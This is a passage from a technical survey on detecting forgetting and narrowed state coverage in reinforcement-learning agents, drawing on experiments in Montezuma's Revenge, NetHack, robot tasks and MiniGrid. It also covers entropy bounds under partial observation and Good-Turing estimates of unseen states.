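An audit of visits from the usual start would show the agent reaching one more state than before, but restarting it in s₁ would reveal that it had become much worse at acting there.

For the imperfect cloning gap, r₀ = 0.99 and r₁ = 0. The probability f falls from 1 to 0.95 as θ rises from 0 to 0.975, then returns to 1 at θ = 1. The expert has θ = 1 and a value of 10. A copy with θ = 0.95 has a value of 9.58, and following the upward slope from there moves it away from the expert, to θ = 0.08, where the value peaks at 9.93. A copy within 0.025 of the expert's θ would instead return to the expert's policy.

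This second example is mild, since the agent ends within 1% of the best value. The copy moves to s₁ on 95% of the steps it begins in s₀, while the fine-tuned agent does so on only 8%. But the fine-tuned agent also leaves s₁ less often, and the two effects cancel exactly, so both policies spend 95% of their time in s₁ in the long run. An auditor would have to count moves between states, or use short episodes, to notice any difference.

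### Room 7 in Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, Wołczyk and colleagues deliberately created a state coverage gap. They numbered the rooms in the order a player has to visit them, so their Room 7 is not the room with that number in the console's memory. They trained an agent on the game from Room 7 onward, using PPO and a bonus from random network distillation. Then they fine-tuned it on the whole game, starting in Room 1.

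Throughout fine-tuning, the researchers also placed the agent directly in Room 7 and recorded how often it succeeded there. Because the game's score changes too rarely to be a reliable measure, they counted an attempt as a success if the agent earned a reward, picked up a new item or left through a different exit from the one it had entered. With plain fine-tuning, the success rate dropped considerably. It began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent started reaching Room 7 by itself, but it never returned to the pre-trained level.

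For most of those 20 million steps, every checkpoint would have recorded almost no visits to Room 7. A room map would have shown no change while the skill deteriorated, then progress once the agent reached the room. As with the unused corridor in the fork, only restarting the agent in Room 7 could show whether it still had the skill.

The researchers repeated the experiment with pre-training from three other rooms. Success again dropped just after plain fine-tuning began. Making the agent rehearse its earlier play prevented the drop in every room except Room 14 and gave a higher score in all cases.

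Some skills survived plain fine-tuning. The agent left the first room quickly, although pre-training had never included it, whereas an agent trained from scratch took a long time to escape the first two. Later in training, the plainly fine-tuned agent spent much of its time in places such as Room 9, while the agent that rehearsed visited a wider variety of rooms. This gives some support to one part of the detachment hypothesis, that an agent with an exploration bonus can forget how to act in places it has stopped visiting.

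### The robot sequence

The third environment, a simulated robot arm, allows tighter experimental controls. In each episode, the arm has to hammer in a nail, push an object to a target, unplug a peg from a wall and push an object around a wall. Wołczyk and colleagues trained a network on the last two stages until it always succeeded, then fine-tuned it on all four.

While the robot learned to hammer and push, its success in the last two stages collapsed. It relearned them slowly when it reached them in training, and did hardly better overall than a network trained from scratch. When it rehearsed the old stages during training, it completed all four in 80% of episodes. The network had a separate output layer for each stage, so the forgetting must have happened in the layers that the stages shared.

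In the last stage, a little forgetting was enough to make the robot fail. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, its success rate was already zero, although the network still gave a high probability to some of the actions the pre-trained policy would have taken. By 500,000 steps, those probabilities had fallen sharply everywhere. The robot later relearned the stage, but the probabilities did not return to their old level, which suggests that it had found a different solution. An auditor who looked only at success rates before and after training could mistake the new solution for the old one.

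The most convincing control reversed the order, putting the two familiar stages first. The robot practised them from the beginning and forgot nothing, and plain fine-tuning did as well as the protective methods or slightly better. Another experiment showed that interference can arise even between two versions of the same task. It used the same two tasks twice, first with every observation shifted by a constant and then unshifted. A shift of 0.01 caused no forgetting of the unshifted tasks, 0.1 caused some, and 1 caused complete forgetting.

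### NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game that generates new levels for every game, so an agent has to learn general skills instead of a route. AutoAscend, a program of hand-written rules, was the best NetHack bot when Wołczyk and colleagues did their study. Their pre-trained agent was a network trained to imitate AutoAscend from 115 billion recorded steps. AutoAscend regularly reaches deep levels, but the network rarely left the first one. This difference in the levels they reach is an example of an imperfect cloning gap.

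The researchers compared plain fine-tuning with three ways of protecting earlier behaviour.

- Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most in pre-training.
- Rehearsal penalizes the agent for departing from the pre-trained policy in stored states, here taken from AutoAscend's games.
- Kickstarting applies the same kind of penalty in the states that the agent is currently visiting.

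The pre-trained agent scored about 5,200 points. The table gives averages over 1,000 games at the end of training.

| Training | Score | Dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuning with elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuning with rehearsal | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Plain fine-tuning cut the score by almost nine tenths, leaving the agent slightly worse than one that had never seen an expert game. Kickstarting doubled the pre-trained score. Score and depth rose together here, but *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) points out that an agent can in principle keep raising its NetHack score forever without leaving the first level.

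The researchers also tested how well the agents played deeper in the dungeon. They saved 200 games at the point where AutoAscend first reached level 4, and another 200 where it first reached Sokoban, a puzzle level. Every 25 million training steps, they had the agent being trained continue from these saves. They counted only the points it added on level 4 and the pits it filled in Sokoban. Plain fine-tuning made the agent worse on level 4, elastic weight consolidation helped for a while, and the other two methods brought lasting improvement.

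### Whose states to restart from

The drawback of AutoAscend's saves is that an agent can fail in a state merely because another player reached it in a different way than the agent would. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) had agents controlling simulated robots take over midway through other agents' successful runs. On a humanoid robot, agents trained with PPO failed from 3.9% of the states in their own runs, but from 81.6% of the states produced by other PPO agents that differed only in their random seeds. Each agent had learned to balance in its own posture and often fell when it started in another agent's. On a four-legged robot, which is much harder to tip over, agents failed from only 3.5% of the states produced by other agents.

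The pre-trained NetHack agent had learned from AutoAscend's games, so it was suited to restarting from AutoAscend's saves. A later checkpoint might reach level 4 with different equipment and play well from there, but play badly from those saves. The drop in points after a restart could therefore overstate how much ability the agent had lost. This is less of a concern for Room 7 in Montezuma's Revenge, because the agent had practised from that room during pre-training.

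The checkpoint handoff in *Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, 2026) is one way to check this. One of two checkpoints plays up to a handoff point, and both then continue from exact copies of the state it reached. Each checkpoint takes a turn playing the first part. This separates how often a checkpoint reaches useful states from how well it finishes once there. Scoring each checkpoint only on the states it reached itself would not separate the two, because a weak agent may reach useful states only when the task is easy. In a text-based household game, a language model trained with reinforcement learning reached states two actions from success about six times as often as it did before that training. It also finished more often from identical copies of a state.

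An audit would test both the early and late checkpoints from states that each of them reached. If the late checkpoint failed only from the early checkpoint's states, the cause would more likely be unfamiliarity with those states than a general loss of skill.

### Was losing Sokoban harmful?

In Sokoban, the player pushes boulders into pits. Solving the puzzle gives almost no immediate reward but unlocks equipment that helps greatly later. With plain fine-tuning, the agent soon stopped solving it. Kickstarting also preserved the skill poorly, because its penalty applied only to states the agent visited, and the agent did not visit Sokoban early in fine-tuning. Rehearsal preserved the skill because the stored games contained correct solutions.

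Ordinary games would not have shown that the agent trained with plain fine-tuning had lost the Sokoban skill while the one trained with rehearsal had kept it. Both averaged 0.00 on Sokoban over the 1,000 final games because neither got far enough to use the skill.

Wołczyk and colleagues consider losing the Sokoban skill harmful in the long term because of the equipment Sokoban provides. This is reasonable given how the game works, but their experiments don't measure the harm. The kickstarted agent largely lost the skill and still had the highest score, well above the agent that kept it. The skill has no value yet for an agent that dies on the first or second level. Testing for harm would require giving the equipment to some agents, withholding it from otherwise identical ones, and comparing how they fare afterwards.

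*Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines forgetting as a loss of information from the learner's earlier state, whether or not the loss affects its current performance. By this definition, an agent that drops a behaviour because new evidence shows it to be useless has not forgotten it. The agent trained with plain fine-tuning hardly ever reached Sokoban, so it had almost no new evidence about it. Its loss therefore looks more like forgetting than a change of strategy based on evidence.

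### What the loss says about planning ahead

The training settings count against the simplest version of the idea that fine-tuning shortened the agent's planning horizon, so that it gave less weight to distant rewards. The discount factor in NetHack was 0.999999, at which a reward 10,000 steps away keeps 99% of its value. The objective was also the same for rehearsal and kickstarting, but only rehearsal preserved Sokoban performance.

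An agent can still learn to act short-sightedly when its objective counts distant rewards. Training used stretches of 32 steps, so the agent could learn to account for the benefit of equipment thousands of steps after the Sokoban decision only through the network's own estimates of future reward. If the agent always died before benefiting, the network had no examples of that benefit to learn from. The Sokoban result is consistent with both this explanation and plain interference. To test the effect of the horizon, a researcher could vary only the delay before a reward while making sure that the agent experiences the reward.

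A newer study shows that an agent can plan far ahead and still abandon an option. In *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents without discounting future rewards on Slay the Spire 2, a card game in which a player builds a deck over about 50 floors. The agents won 73% of games at the highest difficulty. Their choices show long-range planning. For example, they would give up over 50% more health for a potion in the third act than in the first, because the fights still to come were harder.

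During training, the game's developers weakened a card called Forgotten Ritual so that it worked only after another card had removed a card from the fight. One agent had been taking Forgotten Ritual at three of every four opportunities. That rate halved within about 35 million decisions and soon reached zero. This was ordinary narrowing, because the card had become worse.

The researchers then restored the old rule. They offered the agent the card 156 times, and it refused every time. It kept ignoring the card for roughly 200 million more training decisions, and after 400 to 500 million it took the card about half as often as it once had. The recovery began only because the game occasionally put a copy in the agent's hand. Avoiding the card had made sense before the old rule returned but was now a mistake, and the agent could learn this only by trying the card again.

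Under the weakened rule, the agent seldom made the play that would activate Forgotten Ritual. In a variant of the restart test, the researchers made that play for it, and it often used the card correctly. A count of how often the agent played the card would not show that it could still do the second step but was missing the first.

### Interference between parts of a game

Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, had already measured the kind of interference that could cause such losses. They divided each game into segments in which the score stays the same. Their agent was Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, which predicts future reward. They trained its network on one segment at a time and measured how its prediction errors changed in the others. They kept the prediction targets fixed so that only changes in the network could affect the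 errors.

In Pong, training on one segment usually reduced the prediction errors in all of them. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments increased the errors in the other four. In Breakout, training on later segments interfered with earlier ones more than the reverse. A rise in prediction error does not prove that behaviour got worse, since a network can misjudge every action's value and still rank the actions correctly.

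In a second experiment, Rainbow with a CTS pseudo-count bonus got stuck at about 6,600 points in Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers copied the network and trained the copy only in episodes that began where the original had got stuck. The copy reached a maximum of 14,500 points. A freshly initialized network also got past the plateau, so the old weights were not essential. Across the Atari games, starting a second network at the first one's highest score improved results by a median of 25%, compared with about 3% for training a single network twice as long.

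Fedus and colleagues conclude that the original network could not learn the new area without damaging the behaviour that took it there. The interference ran the other way in Room 7, where learning the early rooms damaged play in a later one. Their experiment gave the second network far more practice beyond the plateau, so interference may not explain the whole gain. The researchers reply that the original network's stored experience already included that area, and that the network had failed to learn from it.

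### Protection as a test of the diagnosis

If forgetting causes the poor results, preventing it should improve them, and the best method should depend on which states need protection. Wołczyk and colleagues' experiments supported both predictions. In the two coverage gaps, rehearsal worked best because it kept the far states in the training data. Kickstarting failed there because it made the agent copy the pre-trained policy in close states, where that policy performed poorly. In NetHack, the pre-trained policy was decent from the start, and kickstarting worked best.

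*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a similar result for VPT, a 2022 agent that plays Minecraft. When its developers removed the penalty for departing from the pre-trained policy, fine-tuning made some progress and then collapsed.

These comparisons are not conclusive, because a penalty can also stabilize training in ways other than preventing forgetting. In NetHack, the runs protected against forgetting also left out a bonus for random actions that the standard settings include, which may explain some of the difference. The reversed robot sequence is stronger evidence, because changing only the order of the stages removed the forgetting.

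Wołczyk and colleagues list several limits of their study. They tried only simple protective methods, and protection can hinder an agent's learning if its earlier policy was poor. In some environments it may be hard to tell which states to protect. They tested one NetHack character, and their largest network had 33 million weights. They did not study models with more than a billion weights, or methods that fine-tune only a small part of a network.

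### Large robot models forget less

Later work has filled both of those gaps. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. The main model had 7 billion weights. They trained it with reinforcement learning on one task after another, without returning to earlier tasks. They used LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added ones.

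The model forgot almost nothing. The researchers then removed one component at a time. The table shows the final average success across all tasks and the study's measure of forgetting, both in percent.

| Training | Final success | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, reinforcement learning, LoRA | 81.2 | 0.3 |
| Imitation of demonstrations instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9 | 78.7 |
| Small network of 12 million weights | 13.1 | 11.4 |
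| Training all the weights instead of using LoRA | 7.3 | 40.9 |

The forgetting figures in the last two rows may be misleadingly low, because an agent that never learns a task well has little to forget. The researchers also measured how strongly updates for new tasks affected weights that were important for old ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.16 in the small network and 0.02 in the large one, which fits the interference explanation.

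*RL's Razor* (2025) likewise found that reinforcement learning disturbs old skills less than imitation does, including on simulated robot tasks. The further the fine-tuned policy moved from the original, the more the model forgot. But plain fine-tuning in NetHack also used reinforcement learning on the agent's own experience, and it caused severe forgetting, so training on that experience is not enough by itself to preserve old skills.

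The size of the updates may also matter. The Slay the Spire agents had only about five million weights outside a lookup table, and training adjusted all of them. Wang and colleagues kept each change to the policy about 20 times smaller than usual. After adapting to the game update that weakened Forgotten Ritual, the agents played the old version as well as agents that had never switched from it. Their task was also easier than the NetHack agent's, because most of the game stayed the same and they kept practising that part.

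An agent that fails a restart test may still retain some of what it learned. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that knowledge of old tasks can remain in a model's internal representations even when its performance on them seems to have dropped. An auditor can check for this by briefly retraining the late checkpoint in the abandoned region, alongside a network that never learned to play there. If the late checkpoint recovers much faster than the other network learns, it had retained part of the skill.

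## MiniGrid and what partial observation hides

MiniGrid is a library of small grid worlds for training agents. Each tile is empty or holds an object, such as a wall, a key, a door or a goal. The state includes the whole grid, but the agent usually sees only a patch in front of it, and different places can look exactly alike. Counting what the agent sees may therefore give an auditor a very different answer from counting where it has been.

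Little else in MiniGrid complicates the comparison of the two counts. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes the worlds as deterministic by default, with seven actions such as turning, moving forward and picking up an object. The screen has no random noise unless researchers add it, and *CIG* (2026) notes that some novelty scores then reward the noise.

### Counting observations and positions

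In *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025) trained agents in four MiniGrid worlds and plotted separate coverage curves for observations and positions. Empty is a bare room with a fixed start and goal. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. FourRooms places the agent and the goal at random in a maze of four rooms. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open a red door before a blue one.

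Each agent trained for 40 million frames, and the researchers repeated every run with five random seeds. All the agents used PPO, either alone or with one of four additions:

- State counting pays a bonus of 1/√N for an observation the agent has seen N times.
- The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) pays a bonus when the agent predicts the result of its action badly.
- Maximum entropy rewards the agent for acting randomly.
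- DIAYN ("Diversity is all you need") first learns ten skills that lead to recognisably different states. It spent 25 million frames on this, without any task reward, and the remaining 15 million on the task.

The researchers tested each method with symbolic and image observations. The symbolic observation lists the object, colour and status of every tile in a 7 by 7 patch. The image observation shows a patch of the same size in 56 by 56 coloured pixels. In DoorKey, the two sets of results are not directly comparable because the grid was 16 by 16 for symbols and 8 by 8 for images.

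The two curves have different denominators. For observations, 100% is the most distinct observations any method found, while for positions it is every square the agent could stand on. A gap between the curves therefore means little by itself, and comparing how each curve ranks the methods is safer.

With symbolic observations, the methods ranked mostly the same by observation coverage as by position coverage. State counting covered both quickly, and ICM covered both more slowly. Fine-tuned DIAYN had the highest coverage of both in DoorKey, FourRooms and RedBlueDoors. In Empty, however, DIAYN struggled to cover the observations. Kayal and colleagues attribute this to most of the views there looking alike.

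Despite its high coverage, DIAYN earned a lower average reward than plain PPO. In DoorKey, it first reached the goal after about 2.1 million frames of fine-tuning, whereas state counting took about 0.5 million frames from scratch.

Position coverage also has weaknesses in these worlds. FourRooms starts each episode on a random square, so an agent that never moved would cover more positions with every episode. DoorKey moves the wall between its two rooms between episodes, so the same square can be in the first room in one episode and the second room in another.

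### Aliasing in the empty room

Aliasing means that different states produce the same observation. MiniGrid's 16 by 16 Empty environment is an extreme case. Its outer walls leave 196 floor squares, and the agent can face four ways on each, so there are 784 combinations of position and direction.

MiniGrid's default view reaches six squares ahead and three to each side. The 784 possible states produce only 109 distinct views, and in 252 of those states the agent sees only floor. If an agent visited every state equally often, its state entropy would be 9.6 bits and its observation entropy 4.6 bits. Bits are the unit for logarithms to base 2, so eight equally visited states have an entropy of 3 bits. These entropies correspond to an effective number of 784 states but only about 23 views.

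Position coverage can therefore grow while view coverage stays flat, as when an agent crosses the middle of the room. The reverse can happen in a world whose layout changes, where an agent that only turns on the spot still adds new views.

Aliasing may also weaken a bonus based on observation counts, since every floor-only view shares one count. In Empty, state counting took an average of 18,428 frames to first find the goal, compared with 15,452 for plain PPO. In DoorKey, where there is more to see, it took less than half as long as plain PPO. These results are only suggestive because the runs varied so much.

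Knowing the position doesn't always remove the ambiguity. In RedBlueDoors, the agent can't see the door behind it and has to remember whether it has already opened that door. Two moments can match in position, direction and view, so neither curve would separate them, even though opening the blue door succeeds in one and fails in the other.

### Hashing images

For images, Kayal and colleagues replaced exact state counting with SimHash, which gives each image a short code and counts the codes. A network first turns the image into a list of 512 numbers, φ(s). The program multiplies this list by a matrix A of fixed random numbers and keeps only the signs:

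h(s) = sign(A φ(s))

The code had 16 signs, so there were 65,536 possible codes. Each sign records which side of a random plane the list falls on. A random plane separates two lists at an angle θ with probability θ/180°, so they share all 16 signs with probability (1 − θ/180°)¹⁶. That is about 0.2% at 60 degrees and 64% at 5 degrees. If the network produces similar lists for a room with a key and the same room without one, SimHash will probably count them as the same state.

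The SimHash agents performed poorly in most of the worlds, and in all four they took longer on average than plain PPO to find the first reward. In DoorKey, they needed about 93,000 frames and plain PPO about 31,000, though the spread between runs was nearly as large as these averages. Kayal and colleagues blame the coarse codes, which can miss important details and change with irrelevant pixels. ICM also did badly with images, so part of the result is probably because learning from pixels is difficult.

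SimHash failed here as an exploration bonus. For the coverage curves, the researchers counted distinct images exactly, which works because MiniGrid always draws the same patch of tiles the same way. An auditor can do this too, and needs hashing only where images of the same place differ.

### What the final policy still covers

Both of Kayal and colleagues' curves are cumulative, so they describe exploration during training, not what the final policy still reaches. Their heatmaps of visited squares are also cumulative, but they come from fixed layouts and include snapshots after 100,000, 500,000 and 10 million frames. An auditor with the underlying counts could subtract each snapshot from the next to see where the agent went in between.

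The states an agent visits over the course of training can differ greatly from those a single checkpoint visits. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* tested several exploration methods in MiniGrid-style worlds, including one with a middle room and corridors to rooms on either side. Several of the older methods visited different regions over the course of training. But in 50 trajectories sampled from one saved checkpoint per method, many of these policies stayed mostly in one region.

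The same study measured how much of the U-shaped maze each final policy covered. The CIC method covered 82% when the agent received its position and velocity, but only 20% when it received images. A random policy covered 76%, more than any of the five older methods trained on images. The paper's own method, ROVER, covered 83% with position and velocity and 81% with images. These agents can be compared by position coverage but not by counts of distinct observations, because an image and a list of coordinates have no common unit.

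### Two opposite errors

Observation entropy can be lower or higher than state entropy. Suppose an agent divides its time equally among eight states that all look the same. Its state entropy is 3 bits, but its observation entropy is zero. If the agent instead stays in one state whose screen flickers among eight equally likely images, its state entropy is zero and its observation entropy is 3 bits.

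The errors can also cancel. If an agent visits eight states equally often, and each state shows one of the same eight images at random, the state and observation entropies are both 3 bits. The observations then seem to measure coverage perfectly, even though they can't distinguish the states.

| Agent's visits | State entropy | Observation entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight states, one shared image | 3 bits | 0 bits |
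| One state, eight random images | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Eight states, the same eight random images in each | 3 bits | 3 bits |

If an agent moved from the last row to the middle row during training, it would stop visiting seven of its eight states, but its observation entropy would not change.

### A lower bound on state entropy

Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs*, prove how far observation entropy can overstate state entropy. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent that cannot see the full state.) Let p(s) be the share of time the agent spends in state s, and O(x|s) the probability that state s produces observation x. The average entropy of observations given the state is

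H(X|S) = Σ p(s) H(O(·|s))

This measures noise. It is zero if each state always looks the same. The bound is

H(S) ≥ H(X) − H(X|S)

where H(S) is the state entropy and H(X) the observation entropy.

The proof goes through the joint entropy, which treats the state and the observation as a pair:

H(S, X) = − Σ p(s) O(x|s) log [p(s) O(x|s)]

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so this splits into H(S) + H(X|S).

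The probability of observation x is p(x) = Σ p(s) O(x|s), summed over states. Every term is non-negative, so p(x) ≥ p(s) O(x|s) for every s, and therefore −log p(x) ≤ −log [p(s) O(x|s)]. Averaging both sides over all pairs of state and observation gives H(X) ≤ H(S, X). Replacing H(S, X) with H(S) + H(X|S) and rearranging gives the bound H(S) ≥ H(X) − H(X|S).

The exact relation has one more term:

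H(S) = H(X) − H(X|S) + H(S|X)

H(S|X) is the uncertainty about the state that remains after an observation, and it measures aliasing. It can't be negative, so leaving it out gives a lower bound.

The bound is useful when the auditor knows that the noise is small. Suppose a robot's position sensor returns one of four readings near the true position, all equally likely, so H(X|S) is 2 bits. If the observation entropy is 7 bits, the state entropy is at least 5 bits, or 32 effective states. If the noise varies between states, the auditor may not know the average noise, because it depends on which states the agent visits. Subtracting the noise entropy of the noisiest state instead always gives a valid lower bound.

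In standard MiniGrid the noise is zero, so state entropy is never below observation entropy, but the bound doesn't limit how far above it can be. An early checkpoint might split its time equally among four places that look different, and a later one among 64 that look alike. Observation entropy would fall from 2 bits to zero while state entropy rose from 2 bits to 6. So a fall in observation entropy doesn't by itself show that coverage has narrowed.

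An auditor should not rely on the same paper's second bound, which uses the largest singular value of the table of probabilities O(x|s). When an agent visits eight identical-looking states equally often, the state entropy exceeds the observation entropy by log 8, or 3 bits. As printed, the bound limits this gap to log √8, or 1.5 bits. The proof leaves out a factor of two, and a later result in the paper builds on the same bound.

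The paper's experiments don't depend on this error. Zamboni and colleagues trained agents in grid worlds to maximise observation entropy and measured the state entropy they achieved, averaging over 16 runs. With little noise, these agents achieved nearly as much state entropy as agents trained on the true states, but with more noise they achieved far less. In a third grid world, observations were nearly random in one part and nearly exact in another. Penalising the agents for visiting the noisy part closed much of the gap.

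### Counting believed states

The history leading to a view can identify an agent's position even when the view alone can't. Suppose an agent starts on an unknown square of a corridor four squares long. It faces right and can see only whether there is a wall directly ahead. It sees no wall, moves right, sees no wall again, moves right again and sees a wall. It must have started on square 2 and must now be on square 4.

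A belief is a probability for each possible state, given everything the agent has observed and done. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s) ∝ O(o|s) Σ P(s|r, a) b(r)

where b(r) is the old belief in state r, and P(s|r, a) is the probability that action a leads from r to s. The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to sum to one. The calculation needs the history but not the policy, as *To Distill or Decide* (2025) points out, so an auditor can use one belief calculator for every checkpoint.

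In *How to Explore with Belief*, Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024) use beliefs to estimate coverage. At each step, their program draws a state at random from the current belief. They use the entropy of these sampled states over an episode to estimate the entropy of the true states.

The estimate has a flaw that Zamboni and colleagues call hallucination. If an agent stands still for a long episode, equally unsure which of eight squares it is on, its true state entropy for the episode is zero. But the program keeps drawing different squares, so the believed-state entropy approaches 3 bits. An agent rewarded for believed-state entropy can therefore raise its score by staying uncertain. Zamboni and colleagues reduce this incentive by subtracting a penalty proportional to the total entropy of the beliefs in the episode.

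The tests used small grid worlds where the agent received a noisy position, the number of its room, or only the side of the grid it was on. All the methods did well when moves were reliable and the noise was low. As observations got worse, agents trained on observation entropy lost much of their state coverage, while those trained on believed states lost less. The penalty improved either learning speed or the final result in every test. It also made the agents less sensitive to errors deliberately added to the beliefs.

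Hallucination can mislead an audit even when the agent isn't rewarded for it. If the agent at a late checkpoint stops looking around, its beliefs get vaguer, and its believed-state entropy for each episode may rise even though it visits fewer places. Reporting the average entropy of the beliefs as well would alert the auditor to this.

A better option is to average the beliefs over many episodes and then calculate the entropy. If the beliefs are exact, the average probability of each state equals its true share of visits, because a state given a 30% probability is the true state 30% of the time. For the agent that stands still, the average is uniform over the eight squares, which is correct if it starts on each equally often. But if it always starts on the same square and the beliefs are calculated as if it didn't, the average is wrong too.

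Computing exact beliefs requires the correct start distribution, transition probabilities and observation probabilities. *AID* (2026), a paper on modelling AI infrastructure, warns that computing a state estimate does not prove that the data determine the state. An estimate that predicts well under one policy may leave out information needed when the policy changes, so a calculator fitted to data from the early checkpoint could fail on data from the late one.

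### What an auditor can log

An auditor with access to the simulator doesn't need most of these estimates, because MiniGrid stores the agent's position and direction as ordinary variables. EnvPool, a program that runs many environments at once, has a version of MiniGrid that returns the position separately from the observation, according to EnvPool's documentation. The auditor can therefore record the position without changing what the agent sees.

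Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers* includes several tools that an auditor could adapt:

- One counts visits to each position, and another counts combinations of position, direction and action. Both keep their counts when a new episode begins, so an auditor has to start a fresh count for each checkpoint.
- Another tool repeats a fixed list of layouts, which lets the auditor run every checkpoint in the same worlds.
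- The "fully observable" view shows the whole grid, but it draws the agent over whatever is on its square. If the agent is standing in a doorway, the door disappears from the record.

For DoorKey and RedBlueDoors, the log should therefore also include what the agent is carrying and each door's status. The auditor can then tell whether a checkpoint has stopped visiting the far room or stopped picking up the key.

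The log can also contain facts that even a perfect memory would not give the agent. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three versions of Battleship. In the first, the agent learns only whether its last shot hit. In the second, it sees all its past hits and misses, and in the third it also sees the ships. Comparing agents trained on the first two versions shows how much a better memory could help. Memory can't reveal the exact position of a ship the agent has never hit, but a simulator can log it.

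Without a simulator, an auditor can still compare the observations from two checkpoints. *InfoChess* (2026), which studies a game with a hidden king, applies a general rule from information theory that passing two distributions through the same observation process can shrink the difference between them but never enlarge it. If two checkpoints run in the same environment with the same sensors, and their observations differ by more than sampling error, the states they visit must differ at least as much. This holds for total variation distance but not for a difference in entropy.

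Matching observations, however, don't show that the checkpoints visit the same states. Kiriukhin (2026), in *Entropy-Rate Selection for Partially Observed Processes*, constructs a hidden process without changing the distribution of everything visible. If two corridors produce the same observations whatever the agent does, an auditor can't tell from those observations whether it has stopped using one of them. The auditor can't run a restart test either, because they can't place the agent in a chosen corridor or confirm which one it is in.

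## File-system exploration and the states a sample misses

A count of visited states is easier to interpret when the total number of states is known. In a generated file system, the program that creates the folders can list them all. In *StateCraft*, Venturoli, Savov and colleagues (2026) ran automated explorers on such file systems and compared the folders the explorers opened with the full list.

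The data were collected to train a world model, a network that predicts how an environment responds to actions, not to audit a policy. This network generates video of a file manager as a user clicks through it. A program explored the file manager by picking folders, buttons and menus from a list of the elements on screen. The data include no checkpoints to compare, so they can't show an agent abandoning states. They do show how much measures of the same exploration can disagree, and how far a statistical estimate of the unseen part can be from the truth.

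### Five figures from one explorer

Each session had its own file system, which the program restored before every run of 300 actions. The training data contain 1,956 runs and 586,210 actions. A state was a folder's path or a type of dialog box, so a folder counted as the same state after the explorer deleted files in it. A finer rule would have produced more states, as smaller cells do for robots.

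| Measure | Result | What it would suggest alone |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct states in all runs | 5,615 | The explorer went nearly everywhere |
| Entropy of visits | 6.70 bits, or about 104 effective states | It kept returning to a few views |
| Folders opened, mean of 60 sessions | 9.6% | It missed most of each file system |
| Folders opened at the first level | 63% | It covered most of the file system |
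| Folders opened at the seventh level | about 1% | It hardly explored at all |

The folder percentages come from sessions of twenty runs each, while the 5,615 states come from many file systems combined. The entropy is low because the agent sees some views, such as the home folder, again and again. An auditor would learn most from the breakdown by level, because rarely visited folders hardly affect the entropy.

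Venturoli and colleagues also estimated from their data where each click leads, then simulated 2,000 walks on the resulting map as a substitute for real runs. The simulated and real explorers visited similar numbers of distinct states per run (38.1 and 37.1), but the simulated explorer reached the fifth level in 78.9% of runs and the real one in only 18.3%. The map left out dialog boxes in which an explorer can get stuck. An auditor who used such a map to save computing time would have badly overestimated how often the agent reached deep folders.

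### The probability of something new

Usually nobody has the full list of states, so the auditor has to estimate what the sample missed. Ecologists face the same problem when they survey a forest and miss rare species. Their methods rely on the species they saw only once or twice, which carry the most information about those they didn't see.

The missing mass is the total probability of all the states absent from a sample. It is also the chance that the next observation will be new. I. J. Good published the standard estimate in 1953, and it also bears Alan Turing's name:

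missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

Here f₁ is the number of states seen exactly once and n is the number of observations. If 20 states appear exactly once in 1,000 observations, the estimate is 2%.

We can see why this works by removing one observation from the sample and checking whether its state occurs in the rest. If it doesn't, that observation would have been a discovery. Repeating this for every observation gives f₁ discoveries in n attempts.

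The algebra confirms this for independent observations. A sample of n observations misses a state of probability p with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ. The state appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected value of f₁/n is Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. This is the expected missing mass for n − 1 observations, which exceeds that for n observations by at most 1/n.

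Individual estimates vary more than that. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) shows that the mean squared error is at most about 0.61/n for large samples. The root-mean-square error is therefore at most about 0.78/√n, or 8 percentage points for 100 observations and 2.5 for 1,000. This bound doesn't depend on how many states exist.

An auditor can also restrict the estimate to a region. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) shows that the unseen part of a fixed region is as easy to estimate as the whole missing mass. For example, they could count only the once-seen folders below the fourth level and divide by all n visits, as long as their choice of region didn't depend on the sample.

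Each checkpoint needs its own estimate. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on the limits of discovery with AI, uses Good-Turing on a program that generates candidate discoveries, and notes that the estimate applies only to the program's current version. Likewise, a late checkpoint's missing mass is the share of its time spent in states its sample missed, so a folder that only the early checkpoint opened adds nothing to it.

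### The number of unseen states

Chao1, which the statistician Anne Chao introduced in 1984, estimates how many states there are in total:

Ŝ = S + f₁² / (2f₂)

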